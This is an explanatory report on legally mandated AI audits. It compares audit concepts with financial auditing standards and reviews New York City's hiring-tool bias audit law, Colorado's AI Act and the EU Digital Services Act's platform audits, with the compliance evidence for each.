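# AI audits and the law: mandates, disclosure and the lack of an agreed procedure

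## What an AI audit is and what a law can require of it

An AI audit examines an artificial intelligence system, or the company that develops or uses it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Lawmakers began requiring such audits in the early 2020s. A New York City law of 2021 requires yearly audits of hiring software, the European Union requires them of the largest online platforms, and in 2026 Illinois adopted an audit requirement for the largest AI developers. But no profession or public body has settled how to conduct an AI audit, including how much to test, which records to request, and how sure the auditor should be before signing. Two competent auditors could therefore do quite different work to meet the same legal requirement.

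The word "audit" is also imprecise. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, Bogen (2025) observes that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund policy paper that predates the EU's AI Act, points out that "audit" in a statute may mean a form the company fills in about itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

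### The parts of an audit

Accountants have a general description of what any such examination must contain, and little of it is specific to finance. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists a three-party relationship, a subject matter, suitable criteria, evidence and a report. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the users who will rely on the conclusion. The users must include someone other than the responsible party, but even a board that wants a check on its own managers qualifies.

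*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the example of a regional insurer that sets premiums with an AI system and advertises "the fairest rates possible". After customers complain, an auditor submits a batch of test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. With access to the insurer's systems, the auditor then traces the gap to stale data from a time when those districts had unusually many young drivers. The subject of this audit is the pricing system, and the evidence is the test applications plus what the auditor saw inside the company. The criterion is weak because "fairest" doesn't specify anything to measure. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and a slogan doesn't meet that standard. A legislature can fix this by defining in law how to measure fairness.

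### What an audit is not

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report such tests, defines an evaluation as the underlying assessment run on the model during an audit. It might be a benchmark, or a study of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. A score becomes an audit finding only once somebody has said which scores are acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit, as that paper defines it, draws on both evaluation and verification.

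Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers attack a system to find its faults. It has two different uses. Bogen points out that a search for unforeseen harms needs a broad set of testers who are free to test as they like, while a test of a particular safeguard may work better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Only the safeguard test comes close to judging a system against a criterion.

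An impact assessment sets out whom a system might harm and how, and is often written by the organisation responsible for the system. Certification ends in a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit may supply the grounds for a certificate, but many audits produce only a reasoned report. In a regulatory inspection, officials use their own legal powers, choose their own questions and can move on to sanctions. They do not have to give an overall opinion.

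Writers disagree about whether checking a company against its own standards counts as an audit. The German Marshall Fund paper reserves "audit" for a check against third-party standards and calls a check against the firm's own goals an "assessment", which it considers less rigorous. Its example is Google, which submitted an outside privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance in a period when courts were ruling against the company over privacy. Under that definition, examining whether an AI developer kept to its own safety framework would not be an audit. Brundage and colleagues would count it as one, provided that the auditor also looks at regulations and industry practice. The broader definition suits legislation better, because a law can make a company's published framework binding and have an auditor check whether the company follows it. The narrower definition is still a useful warning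 that a company writing its own criteria can make them easy to meet.

### Who looks, and at how much

Internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out, get early access to code and data. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that companies seldom share the results and that outsiders do not find them credible. A third-party auditor comes from outside the company, though the company may pay for the audit. Independence depends only partly on who pays. Bogen also asks whether the developer controls which systems the auditor sees, what questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

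Audits also differ in what they examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) separates "technology-oriented" audits, which test the system, from "process" audits, which examine how an organisation builds and runs it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of the most capable AI should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the rest. An auditor may clear the public chatbot while a riskier research model runs inside the company. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may combine into an unsafe agent. Safeguards on the public interface also give little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and run the model without those safeguards.

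The argument for auditing the whole company is persuasive for developers whose worst risks come from theft or unreleased systems. It is weaker for a tool that ranks job applicants, because most of the harm shows up in the rankings, where a narrow audit could catch it. A whole-company audit is also slow and expensive, and it requires the company to open far more of its records.

### Two sorts of standard, and the case of finance

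Financial auditing has separate rules for companies and auditors, while AI laws tend to run the two together. Accounting rules cover matters such as when a company books a sale and how it values its stock. Auditing standards cover how an auditor checks that the company followed those rules, including who is qualified to do the work, how much evidence is enough and what the report must contain. An AI law might require a developer to limit some risk and undergo an audit without specifying what the auditor has to do. A law could also set rules for the auditor but none for the developer, which would leave even a careful, independent auditor with nothing to judge the developer against.

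Research on AI audits has both gaps. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and that criteria varied widely as a result. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the field's youth explains some of this. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a named quality standard. Several groups have drafted auditing standards for AI, but none is generally accepted.

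American accountants call their rules of this second sort "generally accepted auditing standards". According to the Federal Register (2024), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional body, developed the original standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted them on an interim basis in 2003 and replaced them in 2024. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies.

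The replacement, the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), requires an auditor to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor does not meet this requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt their impartiality. The auditor must be competent, must assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and must gather "sufficient appropriate" evidence and document it so that a reviewer can follow the reasoning. The auditor then reports an opinion or explains that they cannot form one. Long practice has established what evidence is sufficient when auditing a warehouse full of stock, but nobody has agreed how many hours of red-teaming are sufficient to conclude that a model will not help someone make a weapon.

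The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which PCAOB rules define as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". This means working until the risk of approving materially false accounts is suitably low. Limited assurance takes less work and supports a weaker conclusion, typically that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a material error. For past financial results, the *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* calls an engagement that gives reasonable assurance an audit and one that gives limited assurance a review. Lawmakers can choose between the two levels, and the EU's rules on sustainability reporting require only limited assurance, as the accountancy firm MHA explains. An AI statute that requires an "audit" without specifying the level of assurance leaves that choice to whoever signs the report. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for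 AI, and judged in January 2026 that the upper two, which aim to rule out deliberate deception by the company, were not yet feasible.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026), inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose which audits to review, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. They read the working papers, interview the team, put suspected faults to the firm in writing and publish a report. They can refer serious matters for enforcement. They see the auditor's file but have no direct access to the client's books.

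Even with all this in place, audits often have faults. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that in 2025 inspectors found too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, and in about a third at the next two. Among inspected audits of brokerage firms, 66% had faults, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors tend to select riskier audits, so these figures are not rates for the whole profession.

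The 8% may also make the big firms look better than they are. The figure was 20% a year earlier, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the existing trend would have produced 14% or 17%. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, but concedes that this is only a guess because the inspection process is secret. If the guess is right, oversight weakened without any change to the text of the auditing standards.

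Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem carries over fairly directly to AI, because the market for auditing the most advanced AI developers has only a few large clients.

### What standing the law can give an audit

The simplest mandate is a law that orders companies to obtain an audit and penalises those that don't. A regulator can place a similar duty on a single company. The US Federal Trade Commission does this when it settles privacy cases on condition that the company pays for outside assessments, as it did with Google.

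A law can also ban the sale of a product until it has passed an audit. In the EU's version, called conformity assessment, a company must show before sale that its product meets the legal requirements. For some products, the assessment must be done by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Checking a product before sale is attractive because it can catch problems before they cause harm. But AI systems change after sale, so an early check quickly goes out of date.

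Elsewhere, an audit is one way to prove compliance with a legal requirement. A company that passes gains a presumption that it has met the requirement, or even immunity from some lawsuits. The lack of an auditing standard is more dangerous here than where the law mandates audits, because a poor audit that confers immunity doesn't just waste money but also takes a remedy away from the people the system injured.

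Companies also commit to audits voluntarily. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. According to the German Marshall Fund paper, the auditors' 89-page report of July 2020 described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals, but not all. The auditors were independent and blunt, but they had no agreed standard to work from, and nothing obliged the company to act.

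Private research has no legal standing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias. Verma and colleagues count this as an audit, but no one had to give the reporters access or respond to them. Researchers who collect data from websites have feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. Farley and Lansang note that this fear persisted after a 2020 ruling that breaking a site's terms of service for research is not a crime under the act.

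### Six questions for any regime

The German Marshall Fund paper asks of every audit regime who, what, why and how. A comparison of laws needs something more pointed:

1. Who must undergo the audit? A law can pick out a type of system, such as hiring software, or a type of company, usually by size.
2. Against what does the auditor judge? The criteria may come from the statute, from a technical standard or from the company's own promises.
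3. Who does the auditing? It could be staff, a firm that the company chooses and pays, an accredited auditor or the state. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the specialists.
4. With what access? At the end of 2025, by the same authors' account, most outside evaluators of advanced AI could see only what an ordinary user sees.
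5. What does the law require anyone to disclose, and to whom? The public might get the full report, a redacted one or the bare fact that an audit took place, while the regulator gets more.
6. What follows a bad report? The answer may be a fine, a ban on sale, a deadline for repairs or nothing. Publication can itself be the penalty: the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, and can publish them if the firm has not put things right by then.

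## New York City's bias audit law, 2021 to 2026

Journalists and academics audited algorithms, mostly for bias, for years before any law required it. Besides ProPublica's test of COMPAS, the works cited in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) include an investigation of mortgage-approval algorithms, an audit of Google search for partisan slant, and a study by the nonprofit Upturn of the hiring technology of large hourly employers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. New York's city council started with the city's own agencies, passing a 2017 law, described in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), that set up a task force to survey the automated systems they used. In early 2020 council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on employers' hiring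 software. The council passed it on 10 November 2021 as Local Law 144.

### Which tools count, and who may audit them

The law forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed two versions of the detailed rules before adopting a third, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

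The statute and rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), cover software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the rules limit to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The same software therefore needs an audit if an employer gives its score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but not if those weights are reversed.

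The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but not searching a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet. The job must have some connection to an office in the city. The employer or employment agency must obtain the audit, while the vendor that built the tool has no obligations under the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to jurisdiction, since few vendors are legally based in New York.

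An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Almost anyone else qualifies, since DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no training. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool if the auditor is independent.

The auditor must use "historical data", meaning records of the tool's real use. Several employers may pool their records. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, but DCWP has defined neither statistical significance nor acceptable test data. Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex. They exclude applicants who did not state theirs from the calculation, and the summary gives the number excluded.

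### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor does this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the fourteen combinations of the two, but may leave out a category with under 2% of the data if they explain why.

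New York City's required bias audit does not cover age or disability. In 2023 a tutoring company settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The New York audit would not have tested that software for age bias.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a harm to one group that may be unlawful even if nobody intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 requires the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer complies by publishing the ratio, however low it is. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", but ordinary discrimination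 laws still apply.

One worked example in the rules is an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. That figure is based on twelve women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had done so, the ratio would have been 0.44. One person's score can shift the ratio this much in a small group, but the rules do not require the auditor to report a margin of error.

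That example uses the second formula, for tools that give scores. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 15 of them men, women advance at a third of the men's rate.

Pooling can hide a problem too. Take two employers who use the same tool:

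| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 0.85 |

Employer B may publish the 0.85 if it gave its own records to the auditor. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on the pooled records without contributing any. Those records can come from different kinds of jobs, so a tool could treat one group badly in engineering and well in sales and still appear balanced. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

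### Publication and fines

The employer posts the summary on the employment section of its website, or links to it from there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. It does not have to send the city a copy of the summary. It may take the summary down six months after it last uses the tool. The employer must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that a tool will assess them. They may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

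Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use is a new violation. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting. They think lawyers may advise a client with a bad result to risk the fine, because the EEOC or a private claimant could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost much more. No federal agency has offered employers protection for figures published under a local law. If employers reason this way, the publication requirement discourages them from running audits.

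### How to read an employer's silence

Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers for corrections. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

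Nobody outside these companies knows how many reports the law required, so the 5% figure can't be treated as a compliance rate, although Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, write that only 5% of employers posted "required reports". An employer with no visible report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may not have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where nobody finds it, sent its notices by email, or commissioned an audit and not published the result. Some of these are violations and some are not. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance": because the employer decides whether the law covers it, an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

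The replies to their letters support this. Of 26 employers who answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether avoiding the tools helps applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and the law does not require figures on them.

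The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and a half-hour search will miss some documents, but a longer search came to much the same result. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024 collecting every audit they could find. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, and audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

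The published results also look too good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios under 0.8 in two categories before the Cornell search began, and never answered the researchers' questions. This is what one would expect if employers were withholding unfavorable audits, though it does not prove that they are.

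Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. Much of the apparent conflict with the previous result comes from counting whole audits instead of individual ratios. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios, and a single one below 0.8 puts the whole audit in the 53%. Their collection is also larger and runs a year later.

### What the published audits are worth

Auditors were inconsistent in applying even the law's one precise instruction, the formula for the impact ratio. An impact ratio under the city's definition can't exceed 1, because the divisor is the highest rate. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio exceeded 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator. Eleven audit firms interpreted a simple fraction differently, so a vaguer instruction would probably not have produced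 more consistent audits.

About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which gave auditors even more discretion. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would give roughly equal results for every group no matter what the real tool did. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates throughout.

Missing demographic data was the most serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). For example, if 40 of 100 known women advanced, against a top rate of 50% for men, the published ratio would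 be 0.80. With 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.20.

By this calculation, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. This assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is more believable and still large. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various audit standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

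The reports were also hard to tie to a particular employer. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seem to contain results from the same analysis. The rules allow shared data, so this may be proper, but a reader can't tell how much of JetBlue's audit, for example, concerns JetBlue. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year the tool stays in use. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

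Job seekers get little from these disclosures, although their informed choices were supposed to push employers towards fairer tools. The Cornell students often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer posted its audit under a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

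### The auditors' account

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data, because employers often lack the records and the vendors that hold them have no legal duty under the law. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

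This is a small group, and not every firm that had published an audit agreed to take part. Some of the researchers had sent DCWP comments on the draft rules, so they were not neutral about the definition. However, others independently reached the same view on access. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In accounting, an auditing standard covers these matters, but New York prescribed a calculation without such a standard.

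It is also unclear what an audit should cover. A hiring system may combine one vendor's résumé parser with another's ranking model and a cut-off chosen by the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look unbiased on its own yet contribute to discrimination when combined with the others, and that no single party sees the whole system. The rules do not specify whether a retrained model needs a new audit before the year is up.

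### The Comptroller audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies whose audits DCWP had already checked, finding only one problem. They also called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

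*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits, gives more details from the same review. The 17 problems concerned the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and the posting. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. DCWP could consult technical experts at another city office but hardly did.

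The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the 17 problems were among employers that had at least tried to comply. The review shows how carefully DCWP read what employers posted. It can't fill the gap that Wright and colleagues identified, because neither DCWP nor the Comptroller systematically checked the employers that posted nothing.

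DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The reply is weak, because applicants who never learn that a tool scored them cannot complain about it, and most of those who called 311 would not have got through. DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reading of audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

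Wright and colleagues hold that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller maintained that it allows proactive enforcement. The statute does not require a complaint before the city's lawyers go to court, which favours the Comptroller's reading. But it does not expressly grant the power to demand an employer's records, and without them it would be hard to show that an employer that has disclosed nothing uses a covered tool.

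### Changes in 2026

The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. It does not add a standard that tools must meet to pass. In October the full council held a rare hearing on a series of AI bills, where the privacy group EPIC (2026) testified.

The larger change may be at DCWP. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and reports that the agency has more money and staff. DCWP's earlier excuse for waiting for complaints, a shortage of resources, is now weaker.

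According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice that they use it. A bad audit result in Illinois points to a breach of the act, whereas New York's law only requires employers to publish the result.

### Colorado and the choice of metric

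Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took the opposite approach to New York's law. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care and to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering a discriminatory outcome. It also required yearly impact assessments, but it did not specify a metric, and Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that it did not define the information needed for an assessment.

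The omission matters because common measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job and 30 of 100 in another, and a tool selects exactly those who are qualified. The tool is fair by the measure of whether qualified people advance, but the selection rates are 50% and 30%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.60. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to advance ten unqualified people from the second group or turn away 13 qualified people from the first. No adjustment satisfies both measures while the groups differ in this way. Choosing between them is a policy decision, and it is harder if the record of who counts as "qualified" reflects past discrimination.

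An audit's result also depends on which stage of hiring it measures. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that fair screening does not guarantee fair hiring. An impact ratio of 0.85 looks acceptable at each of three successive stages, but the combined ratio is 0.61.

New York prescribed a single measure, a ratio that ignores qualifications but gives readers a common number. Colorado's law would have let each company pick the measure that made its tool look best. The act never took effect, so it is unknown whether companies would have done this.

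Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, according to LawFuel. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to fears of over-regulation, heightened by the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own act.

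The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the remaining duties as disclosure, record-keeping and transparency about automated systems used in consequential decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law applies to tools that "materially influence" a decision, and each company again makes the first judgment about whether its own tools qualify. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

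## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, 2022 to 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to hire an independent auditor every year. The EU wrote long rules for these auditors, but many of the duties they check are too vague to measure. This is roughly the reverse of New York's approach, which gave auditors a formula but no auditing standard. Two full rounds of audit reports and part of a third have been published. They cover recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), targeted advertising and automated moderation, so they record how several firms have audited complicated algorithms under the same law.

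The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The act's strictest rules apply to designated services. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and appealed (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Designated services must assess "systemic risks" each year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, elections and mental health (Article 34), and must reduce those risks (Article 35). They must also offer at least one recommender option that does not profile the user.

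### The rules for auditors

Article 37 requires the audits and leaves the platform to choose and pay its auditor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure in more detail. Before hiring a firm, the platform must check that the firm hasn't sold it services connected with the duties under audit, such as advice on internal controls or content moderation. The firm that audits the platform's accounts may still be hired. Article 37 also bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

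New York's bias auditors often struggled to get data, but the DSA requires platforms to give auditors access to their data (including personal data), algorithms, test environments, staff and premises, and to help them get information that contractors hold. Platforms also give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, and the auditors base the audit criteria on these benchmarks.

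The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on every duty and give each a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Comments may question a benchmark or suggest improvements, but they don't change the finding that the platform complied. The overall opinion matches the worst conclusion, so a single negative makes it negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance on a duty must explain why.

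The auditor also sets the materiality threshold, the amount of error that would change a conclusion, and may state it in words or numbers. If a platform answers 97% of complaints on time, an auditor who tolerates 5% late answers would pass it and one who tolerates 1% would fail it, and both would have followed the regulation. The auditor chooses the samples, which must be representative, and justifies their size in the report. The auditor has to test the algorithms themselves only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary.

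The audit report goes to the Commission and the national regulator. The platform publishes it three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and may redact sensitive information. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform also publishes an implementation report on what it will do about the recommendations, with reasons for any it rejects. A bad audit carries no automatic penalty, though the Commission may take it into account. The Commission must establish a breach itself before it can fine a platform, by up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover.

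### What the reports concluded

Nineteen services published their first reports at the end of 2024. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the social media platforms each firm audited. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

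KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is partly assessing its own industry, but nobody else has published figures this detailed.

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look far worse than the conclusions on individual duties. In the second round, 19 of 23 were negative. The webcam site Stripchat got a positive opinion, Snapchat got "positive with comments", and Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. Most of the difference comes from the rule that a platform's worst conclusion decides its overall opinion. If a platform had 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would have a 95% chance of a negative overall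 opinion. Because most platforms get a negative one, the conclusions on individual duties are more useful for telling careful platforms from careless ones.

The improvement in the table is less certain than it looks. The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the average improves whenever a duty moves from "negative" to "no conclusion", as happened at X. The second round also included four new platforms.

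Sources differ on the number of negative opinions in the first round. KPMG counts 16 of 19 (84%), while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 because it includes qualified opinions as well as adverse ones. In the second round, auditors responded differently to Commission investigations. X got a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations into it, although none of its individual conclusions was negative. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason. X's opinion seems to break the delegated regulation, which allows a negative opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative.

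Wikipedia received no negative conclusions in the first round of audits but had the highest share of any service in the second. Albert found that only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, had changed auditors, so a new auditor does not explain Wikipedia's result. Part of the change may come from how the conclusions were counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article.

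### The same duty in different hands

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four first-round audit reports: three by EY, on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and one by KPMG, on TikTok. One duty it examines, in Article 27(3), concerns users' control over how a recommender ranks content for them.

For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. For YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the setting and reported that the choice affected them, but not by how much. KPMG checked whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the whole audit period. It couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders, and TikTok received a negative conclusion, while the other three platforms passed.

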